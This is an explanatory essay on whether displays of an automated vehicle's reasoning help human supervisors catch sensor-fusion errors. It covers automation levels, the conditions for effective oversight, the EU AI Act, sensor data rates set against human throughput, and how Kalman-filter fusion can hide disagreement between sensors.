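# Human monitoring of sensor fusion in automated vehicles, and whether displays of the system's reasoning help

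## Who oversees an automated vehicle and what oversight asks of them

An automated vehicle uses software to steer, brake and accelerate for some or all of a trip. The software combines data from cameras, radar and, in many designs, lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. This process, called sensor fusion, produces the environment model, the system's current estimate of the road, the objects on it and their motion.

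The environment model is sometimes wrong. It can miss an object, put one in the wrong place or wrongly predict where one is heading, and companies and regulators often rely on a person to notice and step in. That person cannot follow the raw sensor data, which arrives too fast and in too great a volume. They may instead get a display of system reasoning, which is a picture, symbol, sound or text that summarises what the system detects, predicts or plans, or how uncertain it is. One example is the animated view of nearby traffic on the screen of many recent cars. It is not yet clear whether such displays make people better at catching the system's mistakes or only make them feel better informed.

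### The people who watch

Who has to watch depends on the level of automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, sets out the usual scale, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed and at Level 2 both, but the human remains the driver. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the complete driving task while it is active. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, SAE's chart of the levels separates technologies that need human supervision from those that do not. A Level 2 system may cope with city streets while a Level 3 system works only on motorways, so the levels are not grades of skill, though people often read them that way. However capable the Level 2 system is,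 the driver remains responsible for all of the driving.

A Level 2 car has a supervising driver, who must watch the road at all times. The system may not warn the driver when it makes an error, so the driver has to detect errors unaided.

At Level 3 the person becomes a fallback-ready user, who may look away from the road but must take over when the system issues a takeover request. No one expects this user to spot a pedestrian missing from the environment model. SAE rewrote its language on the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 because it had caused confusion, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). At Level 4 no one has to take over within a limited area or set of conditions. The system must manage its own failures there, if necessary with a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is a stop or pull-over that it performs by itself.

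Driverless vehicles still need people in two further roles. While a company is developing such a vehicle, it usually puts a test operator at the wheel, who watches the road much as a supervising driver does, but as a job and for whole shifts. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had such an operator. Once the driver's seat is empty, a remote assistant may respond to queries the vehicle sends. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) defines remote assistance as information or advice from a remotely located human to a vehicle in driverless operation. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives this definition and describes a case in Austin where a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus after a remote assistant had wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals.

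Passengers in a driverless taxi are not asked to oversee it, though they may see the same animated view of the street as a supervising driver and may be able to ask the car to pull over. A display for passengers can therefore succeed by reassuring them, but the same reassurance may be harmful for a driver who has to supervise the car.

### What the watcher has to know

Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for what a good watcher has in mind. Mica Endsley's standard account divides it into three levels: perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next.

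Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the right-hand lane of a city street with its hazard lights on, and a cyclist is riding towards it ahead of an automated car. For the supervising driver, perception means seeing the van, its lights, the cyclist and the cyclist's glance over one shoulder. Understanding means grasping that the van is not about to move and that the cyclist intends to go round it. Anticipation means expecting the cyclist to be in the car's path in about two seconds. A lapse at any one level can cause trouble. For example, a driver who sees everything but thinks the van is waiting at a traffic light will not expect the cyclist to swerve.

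Someone driving by hand would now brake. A supervising driver also has to be aware of whether the system's environment model contains the cyclist or has merged cyclist and van into one stationary object, and whether the car is going to slow down. The driver cannot see the environment model through the windscreen, and without a display has to infer it from the car's motion. That motion is ambiguous because a car that has not yet braked may be about to brake or may have missed the cyclist.

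Transparency is the degree to which a person can tell from the interface what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, describe it as "seeing-into" the automation. They reviewed twelve articles on safety-critical systems, several of them about ships, and found that the literature uses "transparency" and "oversight" in much the same way. They argue for separating the two, because transparency is a property of the interface, whereas oversight also requires the authority and ability to intervene, reverse a faulty decision or adjust the system. Twelve articles are weak evidence about a whole literature, but the distinction doesn't depend on them, since a person with a perfect view of the environment model and no brake pedal can watch the vehicle but not stop it.

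One reviewed article, by Alonso and de la Puente, lists the questions that a transparent system should let its user ask: why it did one thing and not another, when it fails or succeeds, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. An animated view of the street at best partly answers the question about failure, by letting the user see when something visible through the windscreen is missing from the display.

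Transparency is supposed to lead to appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In a car the output is mostly motion, so people accept it by doing nothing. They over-rely when they let an error pass, and they under-rely when they override a correct decision, for example by braking hard on a motorway for a hazard the car was already handling.

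Testing whether a display helps requires measuring separately how many of the system's errors people catch in time and how many of its correct decisions they leave alone. A single average would hide the difference. If a system handles 9,999 of every 10,000 situations correctly, a driver who never intervenes does the right thing 99.99 per cent of the time but catches none of the errors. A display that makes drivers nervous could lead them to catch more errors but also to interfere with many more correct decisions.

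### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, examine when human oversight of an AI system is effective. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it and the person knows about both the risk and the action, is able to carry the action out, and wants to. From this they derive four conditions, and they argue that an overseer is effective if and only if all four hold.

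- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and a button that works only for a split second may be little better.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the decision at hand. That includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.
- Self-control: the person can choose any of the available actions and follow through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can boredom. The authors' own example is a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful to watch that a normal person's mind wanders.
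- Fitting intentions: the person means to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest gets in the way.

Effectiveness comes in degrees. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words like "enough" vague, because overseeing a factory robot takes different amounts of knowledge and power than overseeing a university admissions tool. Their scheme is therefore more a checklist than a way to measure oversight. It also shows where a display fits, because it lists technical features that help or hinder oversight. They credit explanations and readable inputs and outputs only with improving epistemic access, and they acknowledge that part of this mapping still needs empirical research.

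A loud alarm can pull a distracted driver's eyes back to the road and so restore some self-control, but it would do that whatever the display beside it showed. Mostly, the display's usefulness depends on the driver's self-control. Sterz and colleagues suggest that self-control is often a precondition for the other two abilities, and a driver who is not looking at the screen learns nothing from it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a later study that applies the four conditions to job design, ties self-control to stimulating work and autonomy, which employers influence more than interface designers do.

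The authors also treat the first three conditions as the conditions for moral responsibility. A supervising driver who lacked the time or knowledge to prevent a crash was therefore not an effective overseer, and it would be unfair to blame that driver for not preventing it.

A display therefore helps only if people catch more of the system's errors, early enough to matter, without overriding more of its correct decisions. People's reports that they feel informed are weak evidence of epistemic access and no evidence of the rest.

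### What European law asks, and of whom

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act writes a similar list into law for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. In the text as amended to July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including "with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it.

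Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with a near-final draft of the Act, whose five points match those in the current text. The Act's points on understanding and interpreting correspond to epistemic access, and those on overriding and stopping correspond to causal power and self-control. Fitting intentions have little counterpart in the Act, since the law regulates conduct. Sterz and colleagues also found that Article 14 mentions the system's output but never its input. This gap matters for sensor fusion because an overseer who sees only the fused result may have no way to tell that the camera and the radar disagreed. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the clause on automation bias, finding that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

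Article 14 does not directly bind the makers of type-approved vehicles, which are models that an authority has certified before sale. The Act divides products that already have their own EU safety law into two lists, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) shows motor vehicles and their trailers in Annex I, Section B. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the selection in July 2026 to Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112, with a few others applying conditionally. Neither the earlier selection nor the revised one includes Article 14.

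Article 14 can affect cars indirectly. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* reproduces a clause that the Act adds to the type-approval law, and the European Commission's *Article 109* page has a matching one for the law on vehicle safety. When the Commission adopts rules under these laws on AI systems that serve as safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, "into account", which leaves it considerable discretion. For cars, then, Article 14 is useful mainly as a statement of what lawmakers think an overseer needs.

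### Whether a summary can help

One argument for displays is that they could show a driver that a cyclist is missing from the environment model before the car fails to brake. Looking harder at the road could not reveal this omission, and a driver who discovers it only when the car fails to brake has little time left. On Sterz and colleagues' account, an overseer needs sufficient rather than perfect knowledge, so it does not matter that the display leaves out most of the data.

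Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, describe the Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Sensor faults affected a new automatic control system, and the pilots, though trained and with every reason to act, did not manage to intervene because they did not understand the system or even know that the aircraft had it. That knowledge is much more basic than a live picture of the system's reasoning, so the crashes are better evidence for informing people in general than for any particular display.

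The opposing argument is that the other conditions tend to fail when they matter most, and that a display disguises this. Calvert and colleagues distinguish operational control, the ability to work the vehicle's controls, from meaningful control. They argue that accident analyses show drivers who had operational control but not meaningful control in an emergency, and often drivers who could not exert even operational control, although the manufacturer and the law expected them to. A display makes this nominal responsibility look fairer, because people can say afterwards that the information was in front of the driver. Sterz and colleagues report a similar worry among critics of human oversight in general, who suspect that it serves to legitimise imperfect systems. Some of these critics want evidence that people can oversee a given system before any rule requires them to.

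People may notice when they have no meaningful choice. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without one felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and less causally connected to it, than participants who had one. But a supervising driver always appears to have a choice, because the wheel and brake pedal are within reach. The driver may lack the time or attention to use them, and either lack is harder to notice than a missing button.

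Both sides agree that overseers need information, but they disagree about whether a lack of it is usually the problem. A better display should help drivers catch more errors if they miss them because they cannot see what the system has overlooked. But if drivers have stopped looking or have too little time left, the display will mostly change how well informed they say they feel.

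## How much data the sensors produce and how much a person can take in

An automated car's sensors produce billions of bits of data a second, while people doing demanding mental tasks act on a few dozen bits a second at most. A person therefore cannot check all the raw data as it arrives, but overseeing the car does not require that.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, says its sixth-generation system, for example, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and an array of microphones, which together cover every direction out to as much as 500 metres. Cars with a supervising driver use the same types of sensor, though many have no lidar.

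### What each sensor measures and where it fails

Cameras record the brightness and colour of light, and only they can tell a red traffic light from a green one or read a temporary road sign. They work less well in the dark because they depend on light from elsewhere, and raindrops or grime on the lens also degrade their images. Capturing very bright and very dark areas in one image is difficult too. ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a set of live notes from a chip conference, gives headlight glare at night and the exit from a tunnel as examples. Even a sharp image can be misleading, and Waymo (2021) describes a camera that detects what looks like a stop sign, which lidar helps to identify as a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus.

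Lidar measures the distance and three-dimensional shape of objects, by day or night, by timing the echoes of its laser pulses. A pulse takes 1.3 microseconds to reach an object 200 metres away and return. *Lidar and Autonomous Cars* (Verghese, 2024), a set of slides by Waymo's director of sensor systems, describes a long-range lidar that turns ten times a second and measures every 0.05 degrees, or every 17 centimetres at 200 metres.

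Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. The share of the light that survives is e^(−2αR), where R is the distance to the object and α increases as the fog thickens. If fog leaves a tenth of the clear-day echo at 50 metres, it leaves a hundredth at 100 metres and a ten-thousandth at 200 metres, so the lidar may work well nearby and detect nothing farther away. Very reflective objects, such as licence plates and road signs, can return 10 to 1,000 times as much light as ordinary surfaces, and if the lidar's window is dirty, some of that light spills into neighbouring measurements.

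Radar does the same job with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is moving toward or away from it. Darkness does not affect it and bad weather affects it only slightly, but it has trouble distinguishing objects that are close together. In *Sensor Fusion*, Schoettle (2017) compared the sensors of the time with the human eye. The table gives his approximate figures, and the last column is calculated from them.

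| | Range | Angular resolution | Width of that angle at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human eye | At least 1,000 m by day, 75 m at night on low beam | 0.02° | 3.5 cm |
| Camera | 150 m alone, 100 m as a stereo pair | Varies by model | Varies by model |
| Lidar | 200 m | 0.1° | 17 cm |
| Radar | 250 m | 0.5° to 5° | 0.9 to 8.7 m |

A radar at the coarse end of that range could not separate a pedestrian from a parked van a few metres to one side. These figures are nine years old. Waymo says its current radar produces dense maps of objects' distance, speed and size, but does not give its resolution.

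Microphones pick up sirens and railway crossings, and the car can often work out which way a siren is moving before the emergency vehicle comes into view. Wind noise interferes with the microphones at high speed.

Carmakers combine sensors because conditions that impair one type may not impair another. In a keynote reported by Future Transport News, Verghese said that a dust storm may leave cameras with little contrast while lidar still detects objects beyond the dust, and that radar may keep tracking vehicles in fog too dense for long-range lidar. However, Schoettle found that heavy rain, snow and fog degrade both cameras and lidar, and that dirt or ice on the car can impair all three main sensor types.

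The same weather also impairs a supervising driver's vision, which matters for displays because a driver can check a displayed object only by finding it on the road. By Schoettle's figures, a driver using low beams at night cannot confirm or rule out a pedestrian that the lidar reports 150 metres ahead.

### Working out the data rate

The cameras produce most of the data. Waymo gives the resolution of its new image sensor as 17 megapixels. If each pixel takes 12 bits and the camera records 10 frames a second, then:

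- one camera produces 17,000,000 × 12 × 10 = 2.04 billion bits a second, or about 2 Gbit/s
- thirteen cameras produce 13 × 2.04 = 26.5 Gbit/s

The 12 bits per pixel, the 10 frames a second and the use of the same sensor in all 13 cameras are assumptions. Ten frames a second is a cautious choice, since Verghese writes that an automated car typically needs to make decisions at least that often. At 30 frames a second, the total would be almost 80 Gbit/s. With 8-megapixel cameras at 10 frames a second, it would be about 12.5 Gbit/s.

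Verghese's slides give some of the figures needed to estimate a lidar's data rate. One measurement every 0.05 degrees makes 7,200 per turn, or 72,000 per second at ten turns a second, for each channel (one laser and detector aimed at a fixed height). The slides don't give the number of channels or a bit rate. With 100 channels and 64 bits per measurement, both guesses, one long-range lidar would produce about 0.5 Gbit/s and four would produce less than 2 Gbit/s. The raw data rate could be many times higher if the lidar records the whole shape of each echo, which Verghese describes as a way to tell fog from solid objects.

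Waymo's descriptions contain no data rate for radar either. The microphones add very little data, since one CD-quality recording produces about 0.0007 Gbit/s. Without radar, the total is a little under 30 Gbit/s.

Verghese's description in the keynote, "many, many gigabits per second", is consistent with the camera estimate of 26.5 Gbit/s. His 2024 slides give a lower figure of hundreds of millions of sensor readings a second, whereas the calculation for the cameras alone implies 2.2 billion. At 12 bits each, 500 million readings would come to 6 Gbit/s. The difference may be because the slides predate the sixth generation's entry into service, or because some of the 13 cameras have a lower resolution. The true rate is probably between a few and a few tens of gigabits a second. A high-definition video stream uses about 5 million bits a second, according to The New York Times (2024), so 26.5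 Gbit/s would equal about 5,300 streams, although streaming services compress their video heavily and the camera figure assumes no compression.

### How much a person can take in

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They calculate the rate from the number of different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that a typist's choice of key counts as information, but how hard they press it does not.

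Typing is a simple example. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

People also take in information slowly when they only have to memorise it, so slow fingers do not explain the figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so a champion who memorised one in 5.5 seconds took in about 65 bits, or roughly 12 bits a second. Champions at memorising binary digits reach 5 bits a second, and a champion at memorising a shuffled deck of cards reached 18. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports newer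 measurements of 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for pointing with a mouse.

The figure of 10 bits a second is a rounded summary of estimates that range from about 5 to 50 in Zheng and Meister's table. The high values come from reading (28 to 45) and from recognising objects in half a second (30 to 50). Glancing at a road or a display is more like those tasks than like typing, so 50 bits a second is a fairer upper limit for someone watching a car.

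The senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister calculate that one light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 Gbit/s for the 6 million cones in one eye. They round this to 1 Gbit/s and divide it by 10 bits a second to get a ratio of 100 million to one. The figure for intake depends on where one measures it. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain, at 100 million bits a second or less, and *Discrete scaling and criticality in a chain of adaptive excitable integrators* (2022) uses an estimate of 10 million for all the senses together.

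The 10-bit figure leaves out unconscious processes such as walking, which the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei noted could give much higher rates. He called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* summarises the findings as a bottleneck of less than 50 bits a second across a range of mental tasks. The article appears on the website of Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in how much people can transmit. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who had no part in the study, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit.

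The objection may well apply to driving by hand, since an experienced driver makes many small steering corrections without thinking about them. It applies less to oversight, because working out whether the car has noticed a cyclist is a deliberate task, much closer to the tasks Zheng and Meister measured.

### Whether the volume of data rules out oversight

The argument from data volume assumes that a person can oversee a decision only by checking the data behind it. The car's decisions rest on up to 30 billion bits a second, 600 million times the roughly 50 a person can handle, so under that assumption no one can oversee the car.

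These estimates are precise enough to conclude that nobody can check the raw data. Even if the sensors produced only 3 Gbit/s and a person could handle 500 bits per second, ten times the ceiling assumed here, the sensors would still produce 6 million times as much data as the person could handle.

The premise is wrong, though, because it would also rule out ordinary driving. By Zheng and Meister's figures, two eyes can deliver about 3.2 Gbit/s, around an eighth of the estimate for Waymo's cameras. (The comparison is rough, since the capacity of a cell and the size of an image file are different kinds of quantity.) Drivers have no access to most of that signal. They act on the small part that the visual system passes on, yet they feel that they see the whole scene in sharp detail. Zheng and Meister call this feeling an illusion. Detail drops off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze.

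People also supervise each other without sharing raw data. A driving instructor cannot see exactly what a learner sees, but can compare the learner's steering and speed with the road ahead and press the second brake pedal if necessary.

The car's own software relies on summaries too. ServeTheHome reported that Waymo's chip compresses camera images, losing some detail, and that its models receive only the parts of each image they need. In the design Verghese sketches, the perception software then passes on a list of objects with their positions and headings, and he counts data compression among the advantages. If the list held 100 objects, each described by ten 32-bit numbers, and the software updated it ten times a second, it would come to 320,000 bits a second, or about one 80,000th of the camera data. That is still 6,400 times what a person can take in, so a display has to leave out most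 of the list as well.

Zheng and Meister give an example from medicine of a summary working better than raw data. Several companies tried to restore sight by feeding camera signals into eye implants, but the patients remained legally blind. Zheng and Meister suggest having a computer tell blind people only the important results of visual processing, such as which objects and people are present and where, and note that such a device was already practical in 2018. A display of system reasoning also presents only the important results, but a supervising driver has a harder job than the user of that device, because the driver has to find out whether the description is wrong rather than simply act on it.

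In principle, pointing out an error takes very little information, since five bits are enough to identify one of 32 road users. But the system cannot mark a cyclist it has failed to detect, so the driver has to notice that the cyclist is missing by comparing the display with the road.

Bits per second are a poor guide to how long that comparison takes. Suppose there are 30 road users in view and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being absent from the display. The answer is nearly always "none missing", so it carries only about a third of a bit on average. At 10 bits a second, the check should take 0.03 seconds, but no one can compare 30 objects that quickly. The 10-bit figure comes from tasks that constantly give people something new to respond to, unlike monitoring a reliable car. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, was uneasy about loose applications of it. *Information Theory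 and Cognition*, a review, explains that one difficulty is that the theory deals with whole sets of possible messages, while a thinking person is concerned with a particular one. The driver needs to know if a cyclist is missing from the display, even though that possibility adds little to the average.

Research on human throughput does support a narrower concern, that checking the display against the road takes time away from watching the road itself. Zheng and Meister describe deliberate thought as strictly serial, so when two tasks compete, the second has to wait. A driver might notice an omission in the environment model but miss a hazard plainly visible through the windscreen. Measurements of human throughput don't show which happens more often.

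## How sensor fusion produces one picture and what it leaves out

Sensor fusion usually locates an object more accurately than any one sensor could. But it produces a single answer, which does not show whether the sensors agreed. Before an object appears on a display, the software has dropped weak detections and resolved any conflict between the sensors.

### From measurements to tracked objects

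The sensors report at different rates and with different delays, so the software first has to work out when each measurement was taken. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a radar measurement taken at 1.000 seconds that arrives at 1.030 seconds. Suppose the car is approaching a stopped van at 30 metres a second. If the software treats the measurement as current, it places the van 0.9 metres too far away. To avoid this, it can keep a short history of its estimates, insert the late measurement at the right moment and recalculate the later estimates. It may discard a measurement older than the history.

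The software also needs the exact position and direction of each sensor on the car. Engineers measure these by calibration, but temperature changes, wear and firmware updates can shift the values later. If a camera points one degree off, an object 100 metres away appears 1.7 metres to one side, about half a lane. An error of one milliradian, about a seventeenth of a degree, shifts the object by 10 centimetres at that distance. Gammelli and colleagues warn that an error this small can grow to a metre at long range, but that would take a distance of a kilometre.

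In the next step, detection, a neural network turns the pixels or lidar points into candidate objects, each with a position, a category and a confidence score. The software then discards candidates that score below a minimum.

The system then matches the remaining detections to the objects it is already tracking. For each tracked object, it predicts where the next detection should appear and considers only detections close to that point. In dense traffic this can reduce the candidates from dozens to a handful. The simplest method then pairs detections with objects so that the total distance between predicted and detected positions is as small as possible, but it can swap the identities of two pedestrians who cross paths. More complex methods keep several possible matches open for a few frames until later detections fit one of them better.

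A detection that matches no tracked object may start a new one, usually after a short trial period. If the rule is three detections within five frames, at ten frames a second, a pedestrian who steps out from behind the van becomes a confirmed object no sooner than 0.2 seconds after the first detection. When a tracked object has no matching detection, the software moves it along its expected path for a limited time and then deletes it.

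For each tracked object, state estimation combines the matched measurements into a position and speed, with an uncertainty for each. Finally, the system predicts what the object will do over the next few seconds. A simple predictor assumes constant velocity, so it would predict that a cyclist approaching a stopped van from behind will ride into it. Current systems use trained networks, which can take the van into account.

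### Combining two distances

The standard tool for state estimation is the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting an object's state and correcting the prediction with new measurements. The correction gives each source a weight equal to one divided by its variance, the square of its standard deviation. For two measurements z₁ and z₂ of the same quantity, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ₁ and σ₂, the fused estimate and its standard deviation σ are:

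- estimate = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)
- 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Suppose the radar measures 50 metres to the van, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the camera software estimates 46 metres, with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The radar's weight is 1 and the camera's is 1/9.

- estimate = (50 + 46/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 49.6 m
- σ = √(1 / (1 + 1/9)) = √0.9 = 0.95 m

The combined estimate stays close to the radar's value because the radar is more precise, but the camera still reduces the uncertainty slightly, from the radar's 1 metre to 0.95 metres. Under these assumptions, adding a second sensor always reduces the stated uncertainty, however poor that sensor is.

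Now suppose the camera software estimates 38 metres instead. The fused estimate moves to (50 + 38/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 48.8 metres, but the standard deviation is still 0.95 metres, because the formula for σ contains only the sensors' usual errors and not the measured values. The two distances are 12 metres apart, so at least one is probably badly wrong, yet the stated certainty is the same as if the sensors had agreed perfectly. If the camera is right, the van is 10.8 metres closer than the fused estimate puts it, or 0.7 seconds of travel at 15 metres a second.

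Repeated readings can make the overconfidence worse. If the car follows another at a constant distance and receives the same pair of readings ten times, treating the ten pairs as independent cuts the standard deviation to 0.3 metres while the estimate stays at 48.8 metres. Real filters add uncertainty at each step to allow for unexpected motion, so the standard deviation falls more slowly. But a sensor error with a physical cause, such as glare, is likely to recur a tenth of a second later, and Gammelli and colleagues warn that treating related errors as independent produces overconfident estimates.

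### Testing whether the sensors agree

Engineers can recover the conflict between two sensors with a consistency test. They square the difference between the sensors' values and divide the result by the sum of the two variances. When both sensors perform as specified, the statistic for a single quantity such as distance follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it stays below 3.84 in 95 per cent of cases. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) sets out this distribution for a Kalman filter.

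| | Camera estimate of 46 m | Camera estimate of 38 m |
|---|---|---|
| Fused distance | 49.6 m | 48.8 m |
| Stated standard deviation | 0.95 m | 0.95 m |
| Gap between the sensors | 4 m | 12 m |
| Gap squared / summed variance | 16 / 10 = 1.6 | 144 / 10 = 14.4 |
| Above the threshold of 3.84 | No | Yes |

The difference between the two sensors' readings has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16 metres, so the 12-metre gap is 3.8 standard deviations. Two sensors working to specification would differ by at least that much only about once in 7,000 comparisons.

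The software's response to a failed test often hides the conflict again. *FusionCore* (2026) describes a program that estimates a robot's own position and leaves its estimate unchanged when a measurement fails this kind of test. A car that treated the van the same way, starting from the radar's measurement, would reject the camera's and report a distance of 50 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The software can instead assume larger errors for the suspect sensor. Raising the camera's standard deviation from 3 to 9 metres gives a distance of 49.9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.99 metres. In either case, the environment model contains a van at a plausible distance, with no sign that the sensors disagreed.

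The test does not establish which sensor is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a distorted image and a corrupted radar signal can produce the same gap. It suggests comparing each sensor's data with what its earlier data would predict, since a sudden jump in only one sensor's data would suggest that sensor is at fault. Neither sensor may be wrong, however. If the radar measured the van at 50 metres and the camera detected the cyclist at 38, the system mistakenly matched two different objects, and the environment model needs a second object.

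A display can show any of this only if the developer keeps the test result, passes it along with the object and decides how to draw it. Showing every failed test would be useless. A car that tracks 100 objects and tests each ten times a second runs 1,000 tests a second, so about 50 would exceed the 95 per cent threshold every second even with healthy sensors. The 99.9 per cent threshold, 10.83, would still produce about one false alarm a second. The developer could require three failures in a row at the lower threshold, which would cut false alarms to about one every eight seconds if errors were independent from one moment to the next. But errors often aren't independent, and the rule would also delay the display of a real conflict by 0.2 seconds.

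### Where in the chain the data meet

The van example assumes that the radar and the camera each produce a distance, as they do in late fusion. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines only the finished detections. This lets the software compare the detections before combining them, but it can also lose an object that each sensor detects faintly. If the camera's and the lidar's detectors both score the cyclist just below their minimums, both discard the cyclist before any comparison, although the two weak signals together might have been enough to register the cyclist.

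Early fusion combines nearly raw data, for example by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching camera pixel. No detector has discarded any information at this stage, but small timing or calibration errors do more harm and there is much more data. *InterFuserDVS* (2026) describes a further problem called modality collapse, in which a network trained on the combined data comes to rely on the stronger sensor and does not use the weaker one.

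Most current research combines sensor data partway through processing. A separate network for each sensor converts its data into features, which are long lists of numbers that training has made useful for the task. Another network then combines the features and detects objects from the result. *GMF-Drive* (2025) and a review, *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), both describe this as the most common method. Gammelli and colleagues recommend it within a single vehicle. They would keep an early-fusion path only where safety requires one, such as for an emergency brake that works directly from raw radar data.

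Middle fusion can combine weak evidence that late fusion would discard. But the network outputs one distance, so the radar's 50 metres and the camera's 38 may never exist as separate numbers. The gap between them can't be tested unless developers add a separate output for each sensor.

Some newer designs keep the sensors partly separate. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) uses three parallel decoders, one for the camera, one for the lidar and one for both, and selects one of them for each possible object. *SARFusion* (2026) makes a similar choice based on both the overall scene and the evidence around each object. Both are meant to improve detection. The choice might also be useful to a driver, but only if the system reports it, because a cyclist's position has less corroboration when it comes from the camera alone.

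### Grids seen from above

To combine features from different sensors, the software has to place them in a shared coordinate system. Many systems now use a bird's-eye view (BEV), a grid laid over the ground around the car, which the survey *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes as a mainstream approach. Lidar points fit into the grid easily because they already have three-dimensional positions. A camera pixel gives only a direction, so the software must either estimate its depth or use a network trained to gather evidence for each cell from the relevant parts of the images.

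In *Programmable Systems for Intelligence in Automobiles (PRYSTINE)*, Druml, Debaillie and colleagues describe an older test car whose software overlaid detected objects, drivable areas and traffic rules on a single two-dimensional map. The car used this map to plan its path, and a person could have read it. A modern BEV grid is more complex and much harder to read. If it covered 100 by 100 metres in half-metre cells, with 256 features in each cell, it would contain about 10 million numbers, few of which would mean anything to a person. Further networks have to extract objects from the grid before anyone can draw them.

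Occupancy networks divide the space around the car into small blocks and estimate whether something fills each one. Some also estimate what it is or how it is moving. A detector trained on cars, pedestrians and cyclists might miss a mattress on a motorway, but an occupancy network can mark the space as filled without identifying what is there. The filled blocks alone, though, do not separate a cyclist from a van or connect either to its position a second ago.

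### Models without a list of objects

*BLUE* (2026) describes a shift in research from chains of separate modules to end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into driving actions. These models do not have to produce a list of objects. *AutoE2E* (2026), a recent example, plans ten times a second from a camera-based bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid. It has no language component, so it produces no written reasoning either.

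Companies have also moved away from modular systems. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design, although its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the modular version had been much easier to debug. Wayve, a British developer, trains a single large model for the whole driving task.

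Waymo combines the two approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a sensor fusion encoder that merges camera, lidar and radar data over time. The encoder outputs objects and their properties, along with embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers like the features in a BEV grid. A second component uses camera images to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path, and a separate layer checks that path before the car follows it.

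Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, not how they divide it up. Waymo trains its modules together, so an error in the final driving decision changes the earlier modules too. Because the system still represents objects explicitly, engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the fusion module found everything it should have. They cannot do this directly with a model that outputs only a path.

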